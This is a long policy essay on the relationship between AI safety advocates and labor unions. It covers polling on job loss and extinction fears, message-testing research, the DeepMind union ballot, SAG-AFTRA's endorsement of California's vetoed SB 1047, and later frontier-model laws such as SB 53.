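Unlike actors, an AI lab's own engineers can strike against it. *Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many safety advocates use, proposes a union of AI developers across several companies. Its members would be hard to replace, and if they stopped work at competing labs at the same time, no lab would have to fear falling behind by slowing down alone. The union could also protect staff who report dangers.

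Commenters doubted that developers would want this. Some researchers had left Google for companies like OpenAI because they found Google too cautious, and developers might lose their jobs in a pause. One commenter pointed out that workers often act on dangers to themselves but much less often on harms to outsiders, such as pollution. Another asked how anyone could honestly recruit developers who do not believe in extinction risk. The poster replied that managers who had to bargain with a union would probably be more cautious than managers acting alone, and said they knew of no union that had pushed for acceleration. Mills Rodrigo's account of unions backing the AI industry weakens that reply.

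The closest thing to a test is at Google DeepMind in London. On November 12, 2026, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes a WIRED report, puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, while *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts it at 1,200. The company says it has listened to supporters and opponents and has acted in good faith.

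The staff's reasons have little to do with extinction. Two organizers told Steinhorn about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza and about AI's usefulness to authoritarian governments. They want a contract that lets employees refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially work on systems that would let armies automate killing or governments conduct surveillance. Such a clause could matter for catastrophic risk if it also covered, for example, work on a model that had failed its safety tests, but nothing in the organizers' account suggests that they are asking for this.

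Elsewhere the connection is weaker still. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that AI and the immigration agency ICE are giving Silicon Valley's white-collar staff new reasons to organize. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) describes a dispute over labor practices. One commenter on the forum had hoped that cleaners and other non-technical staff might put pressure on AI companies. The guards show that such workers can organize at the labs, but their dispute is with the staffing agencies that employ them. Lab staff do not appear to have unionized anywhere over catastrophic risk.

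### What polls show about jobs and extinction

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. At least 70% said so in surveys by Quinnipiac University (2026) and Pew Research Center (2026), and in a Gallup and Bentley University survey described in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

Results on extinction vary much more, mostly because pollsters ask different questions. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a poll on whether extinction was likely, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers one on the size of the risk. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* measure how concerned people were. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could truthfully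 call it unlikely and still be very concerned. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, is the most useful for comparing the two fears, because the pollsters asked about jobs and human control on the same scale.

| Poll | Sample and date | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Americans, March 2026 | Will advances in AI reduce job opportunities? | 70% yes, up from 56% in April 2025 |
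| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, June 22–28, 2026 | Will AI lead to fewer jobs? | 71% yes |
| Gallup and Bentley, in Semafor | US adults, 2026 | Will AI reduce the total number of US jobs over ten years? | Nearly 80% yes, 6% expect an increase |
| The Argument | 3,008 registered voters, May 29–June 3, 2026 | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% yes |
| YouGov | Americans, September 2026 | Does AI causing the end of humanity concern you? | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
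| The Express Tribune | Americans, September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | About two-thirds say at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | US adults, September 2026 | Does it concern you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | US adults, October 2026 | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? And that it protects workers? | About 80% say extremely or very important, for each |

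*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that more voters choose economic disruption than AI escaping human control when asked which worries them more, but it gives no percentages. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

The AP-NORC result suggests that many people don't see a need to choose between the two fears. Fortune quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also brought up *Terminator* and said he couldn't control where AI was going. A campaign would not need to persuade someone like him that the two fears are connected.

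But the two fears don't always move together. YouGov (2025) found that concern about human extinction had risen since March of that year, while fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industries. The two issues also differ politically. Concern about the end of humanity rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 but stayed almost flat among conservatives, whereas most Democrats and most Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should protect workers and keep AI under human control. A union with members in both parties would probably find it easier to endorse a message about human control than one about extinction.

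Voters who think AI will probably kill everyone seem hardly more likely than voters in general to treat it as a leading political issue. The Argument found that only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and left AI off that list, while only about 2% expected extinction and put AI on it. That means roughly 7% of the people who expect extinction put AI on the list, almost the same as the share of voters in general.

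Worry about jobs has limits too, since the same poll found that voters oppose bans on automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing. People do favor caution in general. Quinnipiac found that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slow development. Asked about pace, 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found a preference for slowing development over stopping it.

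Young adults have soured on AI fastest. Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of people under 30 are now more concerned than excited about it, the first majority in that age group. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes toward AI worsened most among the young, including on jobs. This fits the payroll evidence that young workers have borne most of the job losses. However, few people that age have much experience of unions.

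### Which messages move people to act

Polls measure opinions, but campaigns need people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings would make Americans more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 people answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, so each person saw each message about three times. Respondents picked the most and least compelling of the four, which kept them from rating every message as very important.

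Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, followed by children, and the three messages about children performed most consistently. Weapons did modestly well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest overall. According to the abstract, it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but that is a slight overstatement, since people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six.

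Trippenbach and colleagues explain this by arguing that reminders of death make people defensive, that most people underestimate exponential growth, and that people engage less with dangers that have no counterpart in their own lives. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample because it did affect public opinion. They reply that its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

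The 2026 polls make it hard to believe their suggestion that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings about extinction. Quinnipiac's 73% came after warnings about rogue AI agents, which gave people something more concrete to picture than the abstract danger of 2025. But the psychological account may still be right about whether people act, because most voters in The Argument's poll who expected extinction did not make AI a priority.

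The experiment also asked respondents to choose between messages, which shows the stronger message but not whether any of them would get a person to act. Respondents were guessing at their own behavior, and the experiment didn't measure what they would demand. Someone who signs a petition because of a message about jobs may want retraining, a tax on robots or a ban on self-driving trucks. A group that wants limits on frontier models would learn more from an experiment that showed people a jobs message and then asked whether they support those limits.

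Another problem was that participants in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own employment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Sterri and Skjelbred expect people to react this way to slow automation. This may also be the best practical argument for working through unions instead of advertising to individuals, since unions exist to turn private worries about work into collective demands.

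### Does talk of extinction distract from workers?

A common objection to safety advocates is that their warnings draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Nature editorial, which said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for action on actual risks instead. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI and makes technology executives more prominent, which draws attention from present harms. Each step is open to doubt. The success of ChatGPT explains the investment at least as well, and may have caused the warnings too. More investment need not mean less attention to harm. The paper accepts, though, that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could be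 a distraction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks. Other groups read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

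Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. It did not reliably lower concern about present harms. Participants in every group considered those harms more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, reading about extinction also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, though this effect faded in the third.

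The second experiment supports the paper's title less well. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, this drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The larger third experiment found no such drop. So there is no consistent evidence that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, and any effect on individuals is probably small.

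In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" take attention away from present ones, which is about as much as the data support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, posted on LessWrong, another forum popular with safety advocates, goes further and calls the distraction claim untrue.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the Zurich experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open its effect on agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Participants read five headlines once, which can't settle what happens to a legislature's time or a foundation's budget. The paper also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

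The objection is still plausible at this level. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, does not list jobs among its lobbying priorities, and time lawmakers spend on biological weapons is time they cannot spend on warehouse surveillance. However, people who came to AI policy out of fear of extinction might otherwise have worked on something else, so their attention was not necessarily taken from labor. Two years of prominent warnings also did not stop the AFL-CIO from launching its own AI program in 2025. Campaigning on jobs could also distract from extinction, which is the reason ControlAI gives for avoiding other issues. If voters already lean toward economic worries, a campaign on jobs may produce only laws about jobs.

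### Are safety advocates using workers' fears?

On this point, critics can quote the advocates themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred would let workers suffer in order to recruit them. Trippenbach, who works for the Seismic Foundation, and colleagues ask how to engage the public on AI's risks, up to human extinction, and choose to focus on jobs and children because these topics test well. They hope that mobilizing people around everyday concerns will create "policy demand" for wider measures. A worker who read both papers could reasonably wonder what would happen to her job once those measures had passed.

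Safety advocates do not exploit unions merely by having a different motive. Coalitions usually contain people who want the same law for different reasons, and union leaders are professional negotiators who can use the advocates' lobbyists and media attention just as advocates use the unions' membership. A jobs campaign that succeeds on its own terms does not cheat anyone either. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right about which messages work, unions gain from having more people worry about automation, whoever pays for the advertisements.

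The case for campaigning on jobs depends on whether advocates are open about their aim and would still back workers when doing so did nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. PauseAI is fairly open, since it says outright that its campaign is not about saving any one job. The Oslo strategy fails both tests, because it may depend on secrecy and would have advocates oppose help for displaced workers. None of the five safety organizations asks for faster automation, so the Oslo paper is a poor guide to what they do. But it gives union officials a fair reason to ask where a prospective ally stands on basic income or severance pay.

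### Is the movement a closed circle?

The last objection is about who the advocates are. *Big bang, low bar* also quotes a 2023 Washington Post article on how elite universities such as Stanford became "fixated on the AI apocalypse". It describes existential risk as purely hypothetical and derived from "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture", and quotes critics to whom the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". The objection also covers funding, since a small field that depends on a few wealthy donors may adopt their priorities.

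This description of who worries is out of date. The concern that Quinnipiac and AP-NORC measured in autumn 2026 extends far beyond technologists, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Public worry does not make the risk real, but it does mean that fear of losing control of AI is no longer limited to a subculture.

The objection holds up better against the organizations. The labs' leaders signed the best-known warning about extinction, the pause letter's prominent signatories included no union official, and Encode takes money from the Future of Life Institute. PauseAI is a partial exception, since it is short of money and its founder has no lab backing him. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that people in the safety community are unusual in being able to hear about mortal danger and keep working on it, which makes them poor judges of what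 will persuade others.

Outreach to unions could answer this, because unions represent people outside the technology industry and are funded by dues, not philanthropy. But when a union endorses a bill that advocates wrote, the bill gains a supporter while the advocates still decide what to ask for. In PauseAI US's account of its work with the actors' union, the advocates influenced the union. Unions would be influencing safety groups if, for example, a group adopted a demand because workers had asked for it, even though the demand did little to prevent a catastrophe.

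## Why did an actors' union back SB 1047?

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, endorsed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, after AI safety advocates had already shaped it. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against disasters that kill many people. Nothing in it would have protected an actor's job, face or voice, and the union had never before backed an AI bill that did not directly concern its own industry. The union urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, and more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures sent him their own letter. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

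### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. A California bill can have sponsors, which are outside groups that help write and promote it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, a group concerned with the market power of large technology companies.

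The final text of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The operations threshold was ten times the one in PauseAI's proposed treaty. Companies that adapted a covered model with further training would have taken on the same duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. In a June analysis for the California State Assembly, committee staff estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the computing needed to qualify, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

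The duties all concerned "critical harms", which the bill defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
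- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The third item is closest to the loss of control that safety advocates fear. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan explaining how it would test for critical harms. It would have had to publish the plan, though it could remove trade secrets. Before release, it would have had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year, and it would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

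If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also have sued for damages and asked a court to order changes.

### What it offered workers

The bill's one substantial benefit for workers was whistleblower protection. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explains that existing protections mainly covered employees who reported violations of state law. An engineer who thought a model was dangerous often had no violation to report, because few laws covered such dangers.

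SB 1047 would have let employees go to the attorney general or the labor commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. It would have barred employers from retaliating against them or using contracts to silence them. Developers would also have had to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, open to contractors' staff, and send anyone who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

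Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, supported the bill partly because he believes advanced AI could contribute to human extinction. He said he witnessed a breach of safety procedures in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He thought the bill would have prevented this or led someone to report it promptly.

AI workers influenced the bill's whistleblower protections. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google called for better protection because existing rules covered only illegal activity. Shortly afterwards, an Assembly committee led by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recommended widening the bill's protections, and the legislature did so. Meta, Microsoft and Google objected to the bill in long letters to lawmakers that said little about these provisions.

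SAG-AFTRA had no comparable stake. Its members generally do not build frontier models, and the bill did not cover digital replicas, copyright or layoffs. Job losses alone, even for half of California's actors, would almost certainly not have counted as a "critical harm". The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, open-source developers, academics and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, but none reserved for labor.

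SB 1047 lost a provision on economic power before the final vote. According to an April analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the provision would have required cloud companies and developers of covered models to publish their prices and not discriminate between customers. Economic Security California Action had argued for it because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and large models that smaller firms needed. The final bill kept a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

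### The other unions

SAG-AFTRA backed the bill later than two other unions. The state council of the Iron Workers, a construction union, was on the Senate committee's list of supporters by early April, and the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which has nearly two million members nationally, was on the Assembly committee's list in June. Each was the only union on its list, and most of the other supporters were AI safety organizations, research groups and startups.

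The sponsors of SB 1047 listed five labor supporters in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024): SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions, and the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), which represents grocery and food workers.

The other unions' reasons for supporting SB 1047 are much harder to establish than SAG-AFTRA's. The sponsors' statement quotes Wiener and the three sponsoring groups, but nobody from a union. When committee staff summarized the arguments in favor, they quoted the sponsors and, in June, a coalition of labs and startups. SEIU, UFCW, the Iron Workers and the state federation supported the bill, but these documents don't show whether they feared catastrophe, wanted the whistleblower rules or were backing allies. Both the sponsors and The Verge's *Actors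 union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom*, by Garrison Lovely, presented the number of unions as a sign of broad support, but it is weaker evidence of how much any of these unions cared.

### September 2024

SAG-AFTRA's own AI bills had passed the legislature in the same week as SB 1047. Under AB 2602, a contract clause that let a company use a digital replica in place of a performer's own work would be unenforceable unless it described the intended uses reasonably specifically and a lawyer or union had represented the performer. AB 1836 would require the consent of a dead performer's estate before anyone used a replica of that person's voice or likeness, and would remove existing exemptions for film and television.

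Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, called AB 2602 "one of our top legislative priorities" (Los Angeles Times, *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas*, 2024). The union had co-sponsored the bill with the California Labor Federation (2024). AB 2602 extended to all performers in California a protection much like the one the union had won from the studios by striking in 2023. It also gave unions a formal role, since union representation became one of the two ways to make a digital replica clause valid.

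The union had also lobbied Newsom in 2019, when it urged him to sign a bill against sexually explicit videos made without the consent of the person they depict (Variety, *SAG-AFTRA Urges Gavin Newsom to Sign Law Punishing 'Deep Fake' Videos*). That bill, like the two in 2024, addressed harm to the union's own members.

On September 9, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting SB 1047 (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). The next day, SAG-AFTRA posted a call on X to support the bill. On September 11, Lovely published the union's letter to Newsom, along with letters from the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, a group that helps elect progressive women.

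SAG-AFTRA wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", citing threats to its members such as deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses. It also pointed to the disasters that SB 1047 would make developers test for, including biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and called the bill "a measured first step" toward protecting members and the public.

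Deepfakes show that AI can hurt people before the law catches up, but not that it poses catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Most deepfake tools also cost much less than $100 million to train, so SB 1047 would not have covered them. But performers had seen companies release technology first and deal with the victims later, which gave them a reason to doubt that companies would prevent larger harms voluntarily. Fund Her made a similar argument from the history of social media.

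On September 17, Newsom signed AB 2602 and AB 1836 at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles, beside the union's president, Fran Drescher. According to SAG-AFTRA, Drescher called it "a momentous day" and said AI threatened "workers in all fields". Crabtree-Ireland credited Joely Fisher, the union's secretary-treasurer, with helping to secure the signature through her outreach to the governor's office.

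That week Newsom also discussed SB 1047 on stage with Marc Benioff, the founder of the software company Salesforce. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*, Lovely's second article, reports that he worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source software and wanted California to keep its dominance in AI. He distinguished between "demonstrable" and "hypothetical" risks and said he couldn't solve for everything. But he had told the Los Angeles Times that he was undecided, and that with a bill like this it "depends on who the last person on the call was".

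The "Artists for Safe AI" letter appeared on September 24. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024) lists signatories including Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay, Pedro Pascal, Mark Ruffalo and the songwriter Diane Warren. Drescher, Crabtree-Ireland, Joely Fisher and 12 members of SAG-AFTRA's national board also signed.

The artists thanked Newsom for the replica bills and then told him that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about "protecting everyone". They based their claim that AI could cause a catastrophe on the lab employees' warnings about wider access to biological weapons and about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also cited a poll in which 77% of Californians supported the bill, according to Deadline. The letter ended with a personal appeal: "We voted for you." Several signatories were known allies of the governor.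 Abrams had donated $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, and Hamill and Rhimes had backed him during the 2021 recall attempt.

Newsom vetoed the bill five days later, a day before his deadline. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he gave these reasons:

- By regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.
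- It ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom also warned against curtailing innovation. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. The same day, he announced that leading experts would help the state with AI policy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

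The objection about size had some merit. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum, a problem that Assembly staff had raised in June. The law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train. This objection was also the closest to the actors' own experience, since cheap tools had done most of the harm they complained of.

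The objection about settings is weaker, because the same general-purpose model can answer homework questions and explain how to attack a power grid. Nobody can tell which it will do from where it is installed. Newsom preferred to judge systems by their actual risks, but that would also require testing them, as SB 1047 required the largest developers to do. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough, and said he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to amend it.

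Newsom did not mention actors or unions. He listed "disruptions in the workforce" among the current risks that other bills had addressed.

### Who organized the celebrities?

Lovely's articles don't show whether the sponsors or SAG-AFTRA made first contact. There is better evidence about the artists' campaign, and it suggests that the sponsors promoted the campaign but may not have written its main document.

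An anonymous person in contact with the celebrities told Lovely that one of the signatories had written the letter. The source had an interest in making the campaign look spontaneous, but the claim is plausible. The source also said that many signatories had read the whole bill and held opinions on particular provisions. Sean Astin, an actor and board member who had recently earned a master's degree in public administration, published his own detailed letter to Newsom the same day. He argued that SB 1047 was the only bill aimed at the largest language models and the computing clusters behind them.

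About two weeks before Newsom's deadline, the sponsors also used a campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, to ask "creators and influencers" to post short videos and tell other influencers about the campaign. They offered talking points, a draft script and feedback on the videos. At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members, including Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Alyssa Milano and Ruffalo, had posted in support before the letter appeared. Some of them may have used this help, but there is no evidence that any particular actor did.

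By the day of the veto, the two groups were clearly working together. The sponsors' press release offered journalists interviews with Joely Fisher, Astin, Ruffalo and the board members Frances Fisher and Jason George, and listed a Center for AI Safety address for requests. PauseAI US, which was not a sponsor, says it worked separately with the union's representatives on existential risk. So the union had contact with more than one safety group, but it could also reach the governor's office without any of them.

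### Conviction, a common opponent or a deal?

SAG-AFTRA's tracker listed 18 other state and federal AI bills in 2024, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. SB 1047 was not about any of these, and the simplest explanation for the union's support is that its leaders believed in the bill.

The best evidence for this comes from George, an actor on *Grey's Anatomy* who was on the union's negotiating team during the strike. He told Lovely that actors were "the canaries in the coal mine" and had become acutely aware of how much AI would change. He compared Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to speak about the technology's dangers, with the physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*. But he also said "I'm not afraid of AI" and that he only wanted guardrails. His remarks show a conviction that AI needs oversight, but they fall well short of the belief that AI will probably kill everyone.

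Other supporters were less precise about what the bill covered. The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024) describes an Instagram post in which Ruffalo said that AI could aid terrorist attacks, steal jobs and create deepfakes, and asked Newsom to protect people from its worst harms. Of the three dangers he named, SB 1047 addressed only terrorist attacks.

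The comedian Adam Conover backed the bill although he rejected much of the safety advocates' case. In his video he called much of the talk of a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing", but said the billionaires who run the industry were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them. His support fits another explanation, that the union and the artists backed the bill because of who opposed it.

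The letter's signatories mentioned "billionaire opponents" and "a few Silicon Valley giants", and Ruffalo told Newsom not to "bow to the billionaires". The union also had recent reasons for hostility. In 2023 it had fought the studios over AI, and more recently OpenAI had been accused of copying Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT. In August 2024, Newsom had brokered a deal with Google that ended proposals to tax technology platforms to fund local journalism. SAG-AFTRA, which represents broadcast journalists as well as actors, had supported one of those proposals.

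A common opponent also helps explain why the union chose this bill. California passed more than 40 AI bills that year, and none of the others on Newsom's desk met as much resistance from the industry. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, said she saw SB 1047 as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. But Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, supported the bill, and Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs after the legislature adopted some of the company's suggestions. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House and a Democrat like most of the Hollywood signatories, opposed the bill.

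The third possibility is that the union supported SB 1047 in exchange for something else. The state labor federation had co-sponsored AB 2602 and also supported SB 1047, so unions may have been returning favors. Endorsing the bill also took little effort, just a letter and some social media posts.

The timing doesn't fit well with a trade with the governor, though. SAG-AFTRA pressed him to sign a bill he was visibly uneasy about while its own two digital replica bills were still waiting for his signature. If it had cared only about those, keeping quiet for another week would have been safer. The risk was small, because the Senate had approved AB 2602 by 37 votes to 1, but the union gained no obvious advantage by taking it. Safety advocates also had little to offer in return, because the replica bills already had strong support.

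Lovely's anonymous source said that some of the artists felt Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with fanfare, so that the public would think he had dealt with Hollywood's worries about AI, before vetoing "the big one". Others still trusted him to sign it.

The suspicion that Newsom signed the replica bills to soften his veto of SB 1047 is hard to test, because he would have done the same things if he simply liked those bills and disliked SB 1047. His stated preferences support the innocent explanation. He wrote that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days, and the replica bills are good examples of that type. The ceremony at union headquarters did win him public thanks from Drescher at a useful moment, but that doesn't show why he signed the bills.

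Distrust of the companies is the strongest of the three explanations. It fits the views George and Conover shared, although George took the catastrophic warnings more seriously, and it explains why the union cared about this bill in particular. Some leaders, especially Astin, sincerely believed in the danger of AI disasters. The evidence for a deal is thin. The evidence for all three explanations comes from officers, board members and famous actors, so it is a poor guide to what the union's other members thought.

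### What the endorsement changed

SAG-AFTRA's endorsement came too late to change the bill. The legislature had finished with it by August 29, and the union publicly backed it on September 10, when Newsom could only sign or veto it. By then a union could still support the bill but could no longer ask for amendments, such as a seat on the Board of Frontier Models or a duty to report expected job losses. Lab employees and Anthropic spoke up earlier, and both got changes.

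Support from the union and the artists did not stop Newsom from vetoing the bill, though it may have made the veto more embarrassing. He expressed his doubts at Benioff's event a week after the union's letter, and the artists' letter did not remove them. By September 29, the sponsors counted more than 180 artists in support. They also said that over 4,000 people had called the governor's office that month, but did not say how many of those callers had heard of the bill from a celebrity.

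Safety advocates probably gained more than the union did. In his response to the veto, Wiener included Hollywood among the groups that had "found their voice" on AI safety, and the bill's sponsors now had well-known actors willing to speak to the press about it. Before September, most of the bill's registered supporters were organizations that worked on AI. Afterwards, when critics said that only a technical subculture worried about catastrophe, the bill's backers could point to people voters recognized.

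The episode did little visible damage to SAG-AFTRA's relationship with Newsom. In October 2025 he signed SB 683, another law protecting people's likenesses, and the union praised him for it in a statement reported in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*. The union's president by then was Astin, who had published his own letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1047. Two weeks before signing SB 683, and exactly a year after the veto, Newsom had signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at a law on frontier models.

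## Which AI laws did both sides support after the 2024 veto, and which did only one?

After the SB 1047 veto, safety advocates and unions mostly went back to their own bills. Safety groups helped pass laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois. California's unions focused on a bill on software that disciplines and fires people, which Newsom also vetoed. The two sides still kept signing the same letters, because federal politicians kept trying to stop states from making AI laws.

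Two more organizations matter from here on. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson of Oklahoma, works on many kinds of AI harm. The Alliance for Secure AI, led by Brendan Steinhauser, concentrates on the dangers of advanced systems. In the table, "no known position" means silence, not support or opposition.

| Measure | Unions | Safety groups | Outcome |
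|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California: safety rules for frontier developers | No known position | Encode co-sponsored it | Law, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York: similar rules | No known position | Encode worked on it | Law, December 2025 |
| SB 7, California: human review of automated firing | State labor federation sponsored it | No known position | Vetoed, October 2025 |
| Sanders–Casar bill, Congress: ban on superintelligence | No known position | Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban | Unveiled September 2026, with long odds |
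| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, Congress | AFL-CIO and many unions opposed it | Encode and ARI opposed it | Senate removed it 99–1, July 2025 |
| Preemption in the annual defense bill, Congress | AFL-CIO, SAG-AFTRA, SEIU and AFT opposed it | Encode, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed it | Congress left it out, December 2025 |
| Great American AI Act, Congress: three-year preemption | AFT, SEIU, AFSCME and others opposed it | ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed it | Still a draft when Congress broke for the midterms |

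### Frontier-model laws in California and New York

SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report such dangers, and fines can reach $1 million per violation. It leaves out SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and a way to shut a model down, as well as its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

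Encode sponsored the bill together with Economic Security California Action and a group called the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed.

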